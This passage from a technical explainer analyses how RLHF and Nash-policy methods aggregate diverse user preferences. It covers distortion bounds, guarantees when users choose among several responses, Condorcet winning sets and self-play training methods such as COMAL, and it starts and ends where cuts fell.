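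With a KL limit, the loss can grow exponentially in $\beta$. The following example, with $\beta=5$ and three responses, adapts the construction Gölz and colleagues use to prove this.

| Response | Value to 97% of users | Value to 3% of users | Average utility | Win rate against the popular response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |
| Passable | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |

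The passable response beats the niche one in 71% of direct comparisons. But if the developer draws both responses in each comparison from a distribution in which the popular response makes up 99%, the fitted rewards depend almost entirely on how often each response beats the popular one. The niche response then gets a higher reward than the passable one.

This does no harm if the policy can give the popular response. But suppose the reference model almost never produces that response and produces the niche and passable responses equally often, and the KL limit is $\ln2$. That limit is enough to move all the probability from one of the two common responses to the other, but not enough to make an extremely rare response common. RLHF will then almost always give the niche response, with an average utility of 0.03 when 0.194 was available, which is 6.5 times as high. The same failure occurs at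 $\beta=10$ with a niche group of only one user in 4,000, if the passable response is worth 0.1 to the majority and the popular response makes up 99.99% of the data. The available utility is then about 400 times what RLHF achieves.

A Nash policy mostly gives the passable response here, because it uses the direct comparison between the two responses that the reference model produces.

However, the example depends on an extreme reference model. The niche response's reward is only 0.05 higher than the passable one's, while the popular response's reward is more than 3 higher than either. If the reference model gave the popular response even once in 1,000 times, RLHF would use most of the permitted change to make that response more common, and the loss would shrink to a factor of about 1.08.

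### When the developer chooses pairs jointly

So far, the developer has drawn the two responses in each comparison independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the choice of one response can depend on the other, RLHF's distortion under a KL limit can be unbounded, even for a fixed $\beta$.

In a small example of how this can happen, 20% of users value four responses at 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, with $\beta=5$. The other 80% value all four at 0 and choose at random. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and fourth responses, the first and second, or the second and third. The first response's fitted reward is 0.40 higher than the fourth's and 0.34 higher than the second's. Adding the gap between the second and third makes it 0.65 higher than the third's. The third response therefore gets a lower reward than the fourth, which is worthless to everyone. If the reference model produces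 almost nothing except the third and fourth responses, RLHF can move most of the probability to the fourth.

Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about leaderboards. LMArena fits a Bradley–Terry model to votes from many users and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its pairs are not independent draws. They suggest studying whether maximal lotteries or Copeland's rule would be more reliable. Their theorem shows that a badly misleading ranking is possible, but they do not estimate how much utility current rankings lose.

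### The 2026 reassessment

Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the comparison data come from the reference model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares one author with the original paper, takes up this question. It attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between $\mu$, the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison, and the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

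Oko and colleagues' result is for a version of RLHF with *reward clipping*, which truncates the fitted rewards before training the policy. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the log of the ratio between a response's probabilities under $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion grows in proportion to $\beta B$, up to logarithmic factors. When $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the same, the distortion is at most a constant times $\beta$.

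Matching the distributions helps because the policy can then easily produce the responses that dominate the reward fit. In the example above, the popular response would either be too rare in the data to affect the rewards much or be one that the policy can produce.

Brodkey and colleagues state that the favourable result holds when the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the reference model, $\beta$ is at least 1, and the comparisons used to fit the reward are unlimited. They note that the result matches the Nash policy's bound only up to a constant. RLHF could therefore still lose several times as much utility as a Nash policy in the worst case.

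| Setting | RLHF | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit, independent draws | Between about $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ for large $\beta$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| KL limit, data drawn from the reference model | At most a constant times $\beta$, with clipped rewards | At most about $\beta/2$ |
| KL limit, limited mismatch | Of order $\beta B$ in a representative regime, with clipped rewards | At most about $\beta/2$ |
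| KL limit, any mismatch | Can be exponential in $\beta$ | At most about $\beta/2$ |
| KL limit, pairs chosen jointly | Can be unbounded | At most about $\beta/2$ |

The two papers are compatible, since Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch and Oko and colleagues measure its effect. The newer result makes the exponential case look less worrying. If the distortion is of order $\beta B$, it can be exponential in $\beta$ only if $B$, which is already a logarithm, is also exponential in $\beta$. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

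Developers come close to the favourable case if they sample both responses from the fine-tuned model that will also be the reference model. They may be far from it if they reuse public comparisons of other models' responses, and a Nash policy is then the safer choice if the goal is average utility. But a Nash policy relies on a preference model, and one trained on the same mismatched data still has to extrapolate to the pairs that annotators rarely compared, which may be the ones that matter.

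### How large is the loss outside the worst case?

All these bounds allow users to disagree as much as possible. Brodkey and colleagues prove a stronger bound for populations in which one policy can nearly satisfy everyone. Applied to the whole population, it guarantees that the Nash policy's average utility is at least

$$U_D(\pi^*)-\Big(\frac{L}{\ell}-1\Big)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\max_y u_i(y)\big]-U_D(\pi^*)\Big).$$

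The last bracket is the gap in average utility between giving each user their own favourite and giving everyone the best single policy. If those averages are 0.85 and 0.80 at $\beta=5$, the Nash policy achieves at least 0.72, so it falls short of the best single policy by a factor of at most 1.11 instead of 2.53.

Brodkey and colleagues also measured the loss using ratings. In one test, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. In another, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The researchers treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per respondent. At $\beta=4$, the Nash policy fell short of the best policy for the worst-off group by an average factor of 1.27 for the coffees and 1.32 for the explanations. The theoretical bound at this $\beta$ is 2.07, but it applies only to the population as a whole, not to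 groups within it.

These results suggest that typical losses are smaller than the worst case, but the tests were not very demanding. All policies had to stay close to an even mix of the options, which limited how much even the best one could gain. For the coffees, the even mix had a factor of 1.12, which was better than the Nash policy's.

### Which guarantee should developers want?

A guarantee about win rates limits how often users would choose an alternative, while a guarantee about average utility limits how much they lose on average by not having it. If 11% of users value a response 1 unit more than its rival, the other 89% value it 0.1 units less, and all of them choose without noise, the response has the higher average utility but wins only 11% of its comparisons.

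The case for average utility is that some choices matter more than others. Suppose most users find one answer to a medical question slightly more pleasant to read, but the other answer prevents a serious mistake for a few. A majority vote can favour the pleasant answer, which most people would consider the wrong result.

But average utility requires assumptions that can't be verified from comparisons. Researchers have to choose how to put different people's utilities on the same scale, for example by setting everyone's range at 0 to 1. Gölz and colleagues also give every user the same $\beta$, but a careless user's answers may look like those of a careful user who has less at stake. If developers instead ask people how strongly they feel, people have a reason to exaggerate.

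Brodkey and colleagues note that their guarantee about comparisons requires no assumption about utilities, whereas their guarantee about average utility requires choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model. A developer can check a win rate against a particular opponent by running more comparisons. Win rates also give each user the same weight, which is attractive when users disagree about taste or politics and nobody has the authority to decide whose feelings are stronger.

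High average utility doesn't ensure that every user is satisfied either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that when RLHF fails to maximize average utility, some users lose while others can gain. In the opening example, choosing $y'$ lowers utility by 4 units for 30% of users and raises it by 1 unit for the other 70%, so correcting the mistake would make most users worse off. Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for aligning a model with a diverse population.

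When little is at stake, a win-rate guarantee is probably the better target, because it requires fewer assumptions and still limits the loss of average utility if the Bradley–Terry model is roughly right. When a wrong answer could seriously harm a minority, a factor of 2.5 is too much to lose. Developers then need to know how much the outcome matters to each person, which they cannot learn from a single comparison per user.

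## What can be guaranteed if the user chooses among several responses?

If ties count as half a win, a policy can guarantee at most a 50% win rate with one response per prompt. It can do better if it gives several responses to the same prompt and each user picks the one they like best.

### Robust alignment at k

Suppose a policy $\pi$ gives $k$ responses and its opponent $\pi'$ gives one. The user's favourite among the $k$ competes with the opponent's response, and identical responses count as a win for the policy. Cai and Zheng define *robust alignment at k* with a win rate of $f(k)$ as the property that, for every prompt $x$ and every single-response opponent $\pi'$,

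$$\Pr\big[\pi\succcurlyeq\pi'\mid x\big]\;\ge\;f(k).$$

The probability is over the choice of user and the random draws of both policies. As before, it is enough to check opponents that always give the same response. The definition assumes that users (or software acting for them) can find their favourite among the $k$ responses.

A family of policies, one for each $k$, achieves *asymptotic universal alignment* if $f(k)$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows. Despite its name, the criterion averages over users, so some may lose much more often than others.

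How fast the win rate can rise with the number of responses matters more than whether it eventually reaches 1, since even a policy that picks responses completely at random will produce everyone's favourite sooner or later. But if there are a million possible responses and all users share a favourite, 100 random picks include it only about once in 10,000 attempts.

Cai and Zheng's main theorem is that for every population and every $k$, there is a policy $\pi_k$ such that $k$ independent samples from it win at least

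$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

of comparisons with any single-response opponent. This is 67% for two samples, 75% for three and 90% for nine. No method can guarantee a higher rate for all populations. "Independent" means that the model answers the prompt $k$ times without taking its other answers into account. The theorem holds for populations of rankings and for mixtures of Plackett–Luce users.

### A game with k + 1 players

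The proof extends the two-player game that defines the Nash policy. Each of $k+1$ players chooses a policy and draws one response from it. A user chosen at random from the population then sees all $k+1$ responses. For users with rankings, a player's payoff is the probability that the user strictly prefers that player's response to all the others.

The game treats all players alike, the number of responses is finite, and each player's payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities. A standard result in game theory therefore guarantees an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy, $\pi_k$.

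In this equilibrium, the $k+1$ responses on the table are independent draws from $\pi_k$. For any user, at most one of them is strictly better than all the others, and each is equally likely to be that one. A player's payoff is therefore at most $1/(k+1)$. It can be lower because nobody wins if the user's favourite appears twice.

Now let one player switch to some other policy $\pi'$. In an equilibrium no switch increases a player's payoff, so $\pi'$ also wins with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. But this player now faces $k$ independent draws from $\pi_k$, exactly as a single-response opponent does. Writing $\pi_k^{\otimes k}$ for those $k$ draws,

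$$\Pr\big[\pi_k^{\otimes k}\succcurlyeq\pi'\big]=1-\Pr\big[\pi'\succ\pi_k^{\otimes k}\big]\;\ge\;1-\frac{1}{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

The argument depends on a payoff that compares a player's response with all the others at once. Cai and Zheng point out that if each player instead received the average of its win rates against the other players, it would again be an equilibrium for every player to use the ordinary Nash policy.

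Voting theorists had already studied this problem as the election of a committee. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019) introduced *stable lotteries*, which choose a whole committee at random. There is a short proof that they exist. If the opponent had to announce its policy first, the committee could be $k$ draws from that policy, and the opponent would win at most one time in $k+1$. By the minimax theorem, some lottery over committees achieves the same bound even when the lottery must be announced first.

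That proof yields a probability distribution over sets of responses, which is hard to use with language models. With 1,000 possible responses there are $10^{15}$ ordered lists of five, and developers normally train models to write one response at a time. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) showed that, when voters' preferences are rankings, drawing each response independently from a single distribution achieves the same rate. Cai and Zheng, who learned of this result after the conference version of their paper, prove it for a broader class of preferences.

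### Why no method can guarantee more

Cai and Zheng give two populations in which $k/(k+1)$ is the limit. In one, Plackett–Luce users give every response the same reward. Each user is equally likely to pick any of the $k+1$ responses, of which $k$ are the policy's and one is the opponent's, so the policy wins exactly $k/(k+1)$ of the time, whichever responses it gives.

In the other population, there are $m$ responses and all possible rankings are equally common. If the opponent's response is not among the policy's $k$, it is the user's favourite with probability at least $1/(k+1)$. The policy can avoid this only by including the opponent's response. But a set of $k$ can't include everything, so at least one response appears in the set with probability $k/m$ or less. Against an opponent that always gives this response, the win rate is at most

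$$\frac{k}{k+1}+\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\Big(1+\frac1m\Big).$$

With four samples and 1,000 responses, this is 80.08%.

Both populations are extreme. The Plackett–Luce users have no preferences and choose at random, so the comparisons the opponent wins are not evidence that anyone is dissatisfied. The users with rankings disagree as much as possible. When a population has only a few different favourites, a policy can offer all of them. In the example population, the detailed response A and the short response B together include every user's favourite, although the theorem guarantees only 67% for two samples.

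### Why more samples from a Nash policy may not help

Sampling several responses from a Nash policy that has already been trained can give users no benefit over a single response. In the example population the policy always gives A, so all $k$ samples are A, and 45% of users still prefer B. The win rate against "always B" therefore stays at 55% for every $k$. Cai and Zheng use an example with two possible responses and a majority just above one half to show that the guaranteed win rate can stay arbitrarily close to 50%, however many samples the user sees.

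For $k=2$, the policy from the three-player game mixes A and B. Let $p$ be the probability of A. An opponent that gives A strictly wins only if both samples are B and the user likes detail, which has probability $0.55(1-p)^2$. An opponent that gives B strictly wins only if both samples are A and the user belongs to the other 45%, which has probability $0.45p^2$. In equilibrium the two must be equal, since otherwise a player would gain by giving the more successful response more often. Therefore

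$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\sqrt{\frac{0.55}{0.45}},\qquad p\approx0.525.$$

With two samples, the policy draws each response independently, giving A with probability 0.525 and B with probability 0.475. An opponent that always gives A then wins 12.4% of comparisons, as does one that always gives B. An opponent that always gives C also wins 12.4%, because the 45% of users who prefer B to A also prefer C to A. The policy therefore wins at least 87.6% of comparisons. With five samples, the equilibrium policy gives A 51% of the time and wins at least 98.4% of comparisons.

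Most of the improvement goes to the minority. Users who prefer B now see it at least once in 72% of cases, whereas the Nash policy never showed it. The majority, who like detail, now see A in 77% of cases instead of always. The fixed pair {A, B} avoids this trade-off. Independent samples do worse because both are the same response about half the time.

The 87.6% figure depends on counting identical responses as wins, which matters a lot when there are only three responses. That rule would also change the best policy for a single response. With ties counted as wins, a policy that gives A 55% of the time and B 45% wins at least 75% of the time, and two samples from it win at least 86%. The failure therefore applies to the usual Nash policy, which counts ties as half a win.

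Real models rarely repeat an answer word for word. Suppose instead that A, B and C can each be worded in so many ways that exact repeats almost never occur. Suppose also that each user ranks the wordings of the same response in a random order. The rule for ties then no longer matters, and the usual Nash policy outputs only wordings of A. The following table compares the two cases.

| Two responses | Worst win rate, one wording each | Worst win rate, many wordings |
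|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the Nash policy | 55% | 55% |
| Two samples from the best mix | 87.6% (A 52.5% of the time) | 66.7% (A 65% of the time) |
| One A and one B, always | 100% | 72.5% |

With many wordings, the best mix only just reaches the guaranteed two thirds, so the example population is as hard as any other for independent sampling, even though it contains only two opinions. A developer who knows the two opinions should show the user one response for each.

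*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a random user picks a favourite from $k+1$ draws of a stable lottery, the pick has the same distribution as a single draw. The 65% mix is an example. A random user who picks from three draws chooses a version of A with probability $0.55(1-0.35^3)+0.45\times0.65^3$, which is 65%. The mix favours A because more users prefer it, but includes enough of B that a minority user is likely to see it at least once.

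### Independent, coordinated and fixed sets

A policy can draw its responses independently, draw them at random in a coordinated way, or give everyone the same set. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* describes a population for which these methods give different results. Many responses are arranged in a circle, and each is the favourite of an equal share of users. Users like a response less the further clockwise it is from their favourite.

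| How the policy chooses two responses | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| The same two opposite responses for everyone | About 50% |
| Two independent draws | About 67% |
| Two opposite responses, with the pair drawn at random | About 75% |

If the two responses are always opposite each other on the circle but their position is random, a user goes a quarter of the way round on average to reach one of them, and reaches the opponent's response first in a quarter of cases. If the two responses are drawn independently, they may land close together, and the average distance rises to a third of the circle. If the pair is fixed, the opponent can give the response just before one of the two and win over the half of users who reach the opponent's response first.

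In voting theory, a fixed set of options is a *Condorcet winning set* if, for every option outside it, no majority of voters prefers that option to all the set's members. Elkind, Lang and Saffidine introduced the idea in 2011 because a single Condorcet winner may not exist. In the population with circular preferences over formal, friendly and funny responses, any two responses form such a set, because only a third of users prefer the missing one to both.

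More generally, a set is *α-undominated* if, for every outside response, the share of users who prefer that response to every member of the set is less than $\alpha$. Equivalently, the set wins more than $1-\alpha$ of comparisons with each outside response. A Condorcet winning set is the case $\alpha=\tfrac12$. This standard is not demanding, since {A} alone meets it in the main example even though 45% of users rank A last.

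A fixed set can do much worse than a random one. Suppose each of the three styles comes in 100 versions. All users care about style first, and three equal groups rank the styles in a circle, as before. Preferences among versions are also circular within each group, so for every version there is another that 99% of users prefer.

Against any fixed pair of responses, the opponent can give a response that wins at least 66% of the time. If both responses in the pair are formal, two thirds of users prefer any funny response to both. If one is formal and the other friendly, two thirds of users prefer the formal style, and there is another formal version that 99% of those users prefer to the one in the pair. The opponent can give that version and win 66% of the time. The other combinations of styles work the same way.

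Two responses drawn independently and uniformly at random from the 300 win two thirds of the time against any opponent. For every possible pair, some response would beat it with 66% of users, but the opponent must be chosen before the pair is drawn. The guarantee for random sets therefore applies when a model generates new responses for each user. If everyone who asks a question sees the same stored responses, the guarantee for fixed sets applies instead.

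### How large must a fixed set be?

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine showed that two responses are not always enough to form a Condorcet winning set, but that about $\log_2 m$ responses always are, where $m$ is the number available. The second result holds because some response always beats at least half of the others. The developer adds that response to the set, removes the responses it beats, and repeats with those that remain. For 1,000 responses, this takes at most ten rounds.

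Later results removed the dependence on $m$. *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019) converted random committees into fixed ones step by step, which implies that 32 members always suffice. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number to six, and *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) reduced it to five.

*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short version of the proof for five members. It shows that for any number $t$ between 0 and 1, there is a distribution over responses such that, whichever response the opponent gives, at most a share $1-t$ of users prefer it to more than a share $t$ of the distribution. These are the users who rank the opponent's response in the top $1-t$ of the distribution.

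The developer then draws $k$ responses from this distribution. For any given user, a single draw misses the top $1-t$ with probability at most $t$, so all $k$ miss it with probability at most $t^k$. Some particular set of $k$ must do at least as well as the average, and therefore misses the top for at most a share $t^k$ of users. Anyone who prefers the opponent's response to this whole set is either a user for whom the set missed the top or a user who places the opponent's response there. The total share is at most

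$$1-t+t^k.$$

With $k=5$ and $t=0.67$, the two parts are 33% and 13%, which total less than one half. The next table gives the fixed-set bounds for the best choice of $t$ at each $k$. Its last column comes from a lower bound that Charikar, Lassota and colleagues derive by extending Elkind, Lang and Saffidine's construction. For some populations, whichever fixed set of $k$ responses is chosen, a share of users as close to $2/(k+1)$ as one likes prefers the same other response to all $k$.

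| Responses, $k$ | Random set loses at most | Fixed set loses at most | No fixed-set bound can be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 52.8% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 46.5% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 30.3% | 18.2% |

For large sets, Song and colleagues also prove a bound of about $4.91/k$, so the loss of a fixed set shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ too, but with a larger constant.

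According to *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026), it is still unknown whether three, four or five responses are always enough for a majority. Fewer may be enough for populations with more structure. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026) shows that four are enough if users and responses are points on a plane and users prefer closer responses. For a given number of available responses and a given set size, *MILP the Gap* (2026) expresses the exact threshold as the solution of an optimisation problem.

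In all these results, a user counts as satisfied if one response in the set is good enough. Song and colleagues consider this hard to justify for large sets, so they compare the outside option with each user's $t$-th favourite in the set. If, for each response outside the set, most users must prefer their second favourite in the set, Song and colleagues' results imply that 19 responses always suffice and that at least five are sometimes necessary. A user who wants two acceptable answers, for example to check one against the other, may therefore need a considerably longer list.

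### If the user sees more or fewer responses than planned

A developer may design a policy for $k$ responses and then find that users read only $j$ of them. Cai and Zheng prove that $j$ samples from a policy with the $k/(k+1)$ guarantee still win at least

$$\frac{\min(k,j)}{k+1}$$

of comparisons with any single-response opponent. The reason is that samples have diminishing returns. Another response helps only users who have not yet seen one they like at least as much as the opponent's, and each sample leaves fewer of them. The first $j$ of $k$ samples therefore provide at least a share $j/k$ of the final win rate.

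For a population of rankings, a short calculation gives a stronger bound. Let $z_i$ be the chance that user $i$ prefers the opponent's response to one sample from the policy. All $k$ samples lose with probability $z_i^k$, and the guarantee at $k$ means that the average of $z_i^k$ over users is at most $1/(k+1)$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $z_i^{\,j}$ is then at most $(k+1)^{-j/k}$ for $j\le k$, so $j$ samples win at least

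$$1-(k+1)^{-j/k}.$$

For a policy designed for nine responses, this is 23% with one sample and 54% with three. The general formula gives 10% and 30%.

In the example population, if identical responses count as half a win, one sample from the policy designed for two responses wins at least 47.6% of the time. This is only 2.4 points less than the Nash policy guarantees, but two samples from the two-response policy do far better than two copies of A.

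Showing more than $k$ responses never lowers the win rate, but it may not raise it. If three quarters of users prefer A to every other response, a policy that always gives A meets the guarantee for three responses, but its win rate is still only 75% when users see a hundred. When the majority is large enough, a policy can meet the guarantee at $k$ without varying its responses. A developer who expects users to read more than $k$ responses has to design the policy for the larger number.

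A policy designed to offer several responses can do better than a maximal lottery even when the user sees only one. Cai, Frank and colleagues study a model in which users and responses are points in an unknown space, and a response is worse for a user the farther away it is. A voting rule has to choose a response with a low average distance from users, using only their rankings. In the worst case, the average distance is 3 times the lowest possible for a maximal lottery, but only 7/3 times for a single draw from the policy designed for two responses. These figures can't be compared with those in the previous section, which measure the distortion of average utility. But they are a reason not to assume that a Nash policy is the best choice whenever the user sees one response.

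A developer needs more than the pairwise preference matrix to compute a stable lottery. For $k=2$, the game depends on how often each response is the favourite among three. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) notes that a computer can find the equilibrium in polynomial time if the responses and the relevant preferences are known. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so developers would have to approximate the equilibrium through training.

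### Opponents with several responses

The guarantee of $k/(k+1)$ compares a list with a single response. If a competitor's model also offers several, part of the advantage disappears. Suppose the opponent gives $\ell$ responses, chosen in any way it likes. Each of them strictly beats all $k$ samples from $\pi_k$ with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. The chance that at least one does so is at most $\ell/(k+1)$, so the policy wins at least

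$$\frac{k+1-\ell}{k+1}$$

of the time, provided $\ell$ is no larger than $k+1$. A guarantee of 50% therefore requires $2\ell-1$ samples.

Cai and Zheng obtain a better rate if the opponent also draws its $\ell$ responses independently from one policy. A suitable policy then wins at least

$$\frac{k}{k+\ell},$$

and no higher rate is possible in general. If both sides use the same policy, there are $k+\ell$ identical draws on the table, and the user's favourite comes from the first side with probability $k/(k+\ell)$.

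This symmetry would be enough for a guarantee if the policy could always copy its opponent. A minimax theorem removes the need to see the opponent's choice first, as it does in the two-player game. The theorem applies because the win rate is concave in the policy's probabilities and convex in the opponent's. For a given user and set of opposing responses, the policy loses only if all $k$ of its draws are worse than the best opposing response. If one draw is worse with probability $z$, the win rate is $1-z^k$, so adding probability to a good response has diminishing returns, which makes the win rate concave. Similar reasoning shows that it is convex in the opponent's probabilities.

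| Policy's responses, $k$ | Opponent's responses, $\ell$ | Guarantee against any opponent | Guarantee against independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 9 | 3 | 70% | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 9% | 50% |

The two guarantees require different policies in general. The guarantee against any opponent uses $\pi_k$, while the guarantee against independent samples uses a policy designed for the particular $k$ and $\ell$.

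Cai and Zheng leave open the best possible rate against arbitrary opponents. It can't exceed $k/(k+\ell)$, because Plackett–Luce users with equal rewards choose at random from all the responses. The circular population shows that independent samples cannot always reach even this rate. If the opponent draws a random pair of opposite responses and the policy draws two responses independently and uniformly from the circle, the policy wins only 5/12 of the time (42%). By symmetry and the concavity above, no policy does better against this opponent with two independent draws. To reach 50%, the policy would have to coordinate its responses too.

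## Can language models be trained to meet these guarantees?

For every population, some policy meets the guarantees for one response and for several, but a developer still has to find it through training. The usual method is *self-play*, in which the model competes against itself.

### Self-play with one response

In each round of self-play, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a preference model, standing in for the annotators, compares them. The developer then makes the winning responses more likely, and the next round starts from the updated policy. One model can play both sides because the game is symmetric.

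A standard update rule is *multiplicative weights*:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}.$$

Here $P(y\succ\pi_t)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response from the current policy, counting identical responses as half a win, and $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose a developer applies this rule to the example population with $\eta=1$, starting from a policy that gives A, B and C equally often. B gains the most at first, because C is still common and B always beats it. After eight rounds, the policy gives B 55% of the time. A starts to gain on B only when C's share falls below a tenth. A overtakes B in round 16 and reaches 99% in round 108, as the policy approaches the Nash policy. A developer who stops early therefore gets a policy that favours B, the response with the highest Borda score.

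### The latest policy or the average policy?

When majority preferences form a cycle, self-play may never converge. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $b$ beats $a$ 90% of the time, $c$ beats $b$ 90% of the time, and $a$ beats $c$ 80% of the time. The Nash policy gives these responses probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Multiplicative weights moves away from this mix and circles around it. Repeated DPO does the same in bigger jumps. The policy learns to give one response almost every time, the next round's comparisons favour the response that beats it, and the policy switches to that one.

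The average of all the policies does better than the latest one. An algorithm's *regret* is how much more it would have won in total by using the best fixed policy in every round. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average policy's win rate against its toughest opponent approaches 50%, even while the latest policy keeps cycling.

Using the average policy is awkward when each policy is a large language model, because the developer has to store a copy from every round and pick one at random for each request. In *COMAL* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues point out that computing the average output requires running all the models at once, and say they knew of nobody who had done so. Developers normally deploy the latest model, so they need *last-iterate convergence*, meaning that the latest policy itself approaches the solution.

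One way to get it is to add a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ for each player. The game then has a solution that satisfies

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\tau},$$

and multiplicative weights with a small enough step approaches it exponentially fast. But this solution generally isn't the Nash policy of the original game. In the example population, with $\tau=0.1$ and a reference model that gives the three responses equally often, it gives A 55% of the time, B 41% and C 4%. This policy wins only 47.7% of the time against "always A".

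### How COMAL works

COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm) removes this error by moving the reference model:

1. Solve the game with the KL penalty, using the current policy as the reference.
2. Make the solution the new reference, and repeat.

In the example, the share of A rises from 55% after the first repetition to 68% after the second and 99% after the tenth. Liu and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from a Nash policy to the current policy never increases, and that the latest policy converges to a Nash policy.

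The theorem assumes that some Nash policy can produce every response that the starting model can. A language model usually gives every response a nonzero probability, so the assumption fails whenever the Nash policy always gives the same response. The algorithm still converges in the example, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover it.

For the first step, Liu and colleagues use an existing method, Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO). It samples pairs of responses from the current policy $\mu$ and minimises the average of

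$$\Big(\log\tfrac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\eta\tau\log\tfrac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}-(1-\eta\tau)\log\tfrac{\mu(y_w)}{\mu(y_l)}-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2,$$

where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The first three terms measure how far the new policy has moved towards the winner, relative to a blend of the reference and current policies. The target for this movement is $\eta/2$. When users disagree, the same pair comes back with both labels and the targets partly cancel. For a 55 to 45 split, the net target is $0.05\eta$. INPO therefore never has to estimate a win rate explicitly.

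Reaching the Nash policy exactly has a drawback if users will see several responses. In the example, two samples from the final policy are both A and win 55% of the time against "always B". Two samples from the policy after the first repetition win at least 84% of the time against any single response, if identical responses count as wins. The KL penalty lowered performance by 2.3 points with one response, but it preserved the variety that makes a second response useful.

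### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, on 64,000 instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. In each round, the model wrote five responses per instruction, and an equal mixture of two Bradley–Terry reward models picked the best and the worst. The mixture was meant to imitate disagreement between annotators. The same mixture then judged the trained models on instructions from AlpacaEval. The table gives the results for COMAL and for INPO with a fixed reference model.

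| Opponent | COMAL (Llama) | INPO (Llama) | COMAL (Qwen) | INPO (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 92.9% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 73.5% | 79.5% | 76.4% |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 46.2% | 56.9% | 49.6% |
| INPO | – | – | 57.9% | – |
| INPO, best Llama version | 64.2% | – | – | – |

Iterative IPO is a self-play method without a fixed reference model. COMAL beat every competing method head to head, although with Llama its win rate against the starting model was lower than INPO's. Comparing COMAL and INPO only with the starting model would have wrongly suggested that INPO was better head to head.

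The Llama comparison isn't entirely even. INPO and iterative IPO deteriorated sharply after six rounds, so the table uses their best versions, while COMAL's result comes from round 18. COMAL also switched to a stronger KL penalty after the sixth round. The Qwen runs are better evidence for moving the reference model because they remained stable and used the same penalty throughout. COMAL's lead was smaller in those runs. In the 2024 version, which used the smaller Qwen2-1.5B and a single preference model, COMAL beat the best version of INPO by only 51.3% to 48.7%.

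COMAL's advantage mostly disappeared with a judge it had not trained on. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Llama version of COMAL scored 53.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 51.6% for INPO and 50.6% for iterative IPO. But iterative IPO scored slightly higher than COMAL in the other three tests: AlpacaEval with Qwen, and the benchmark Arena-Hard with both models. Liu and colleagues note that Arena-Hard uses one fixed opponent, a setting COMAL isn't designed for.

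None of these opponents was trained specifically to beat COMAL. A more direct test of the 50% guarantee would be to freeze the finished model, train a new opponent against it, and check whether that opponent wins more than half the time. If it didn't, that still wouldn't prove the guarantee, since a better-trained opponent might succeed.

Researchers also can't test claims about individual users with a win rate from one preference model. COMAL's 60.2% against iterative IPO could mean that it wins about 60% of the time under each reward model, or 100% under one and 20% under the other. Here the two simulated users are known, so researchers could report their win rates separately. They can't do this when a single preference model predicts the population's average choice.

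### Training for several responses

To get the $k/(k+1)$ guarantee for $k$ samples, a developer can replace the two-player game with the $(k+1)$-player game. Let $u_t(\pi)$ be the chance that one response from $\pi$ strictly beats all $k$ samples from the policy in round $t$. After $T$ rounds, the regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(\pi)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(\pi_t).$$

Now suppose the developer stores all $T$ policies, picks one at random for each request and takes all $k$ samples from it. An opponent $\pi'$ then wins with probability

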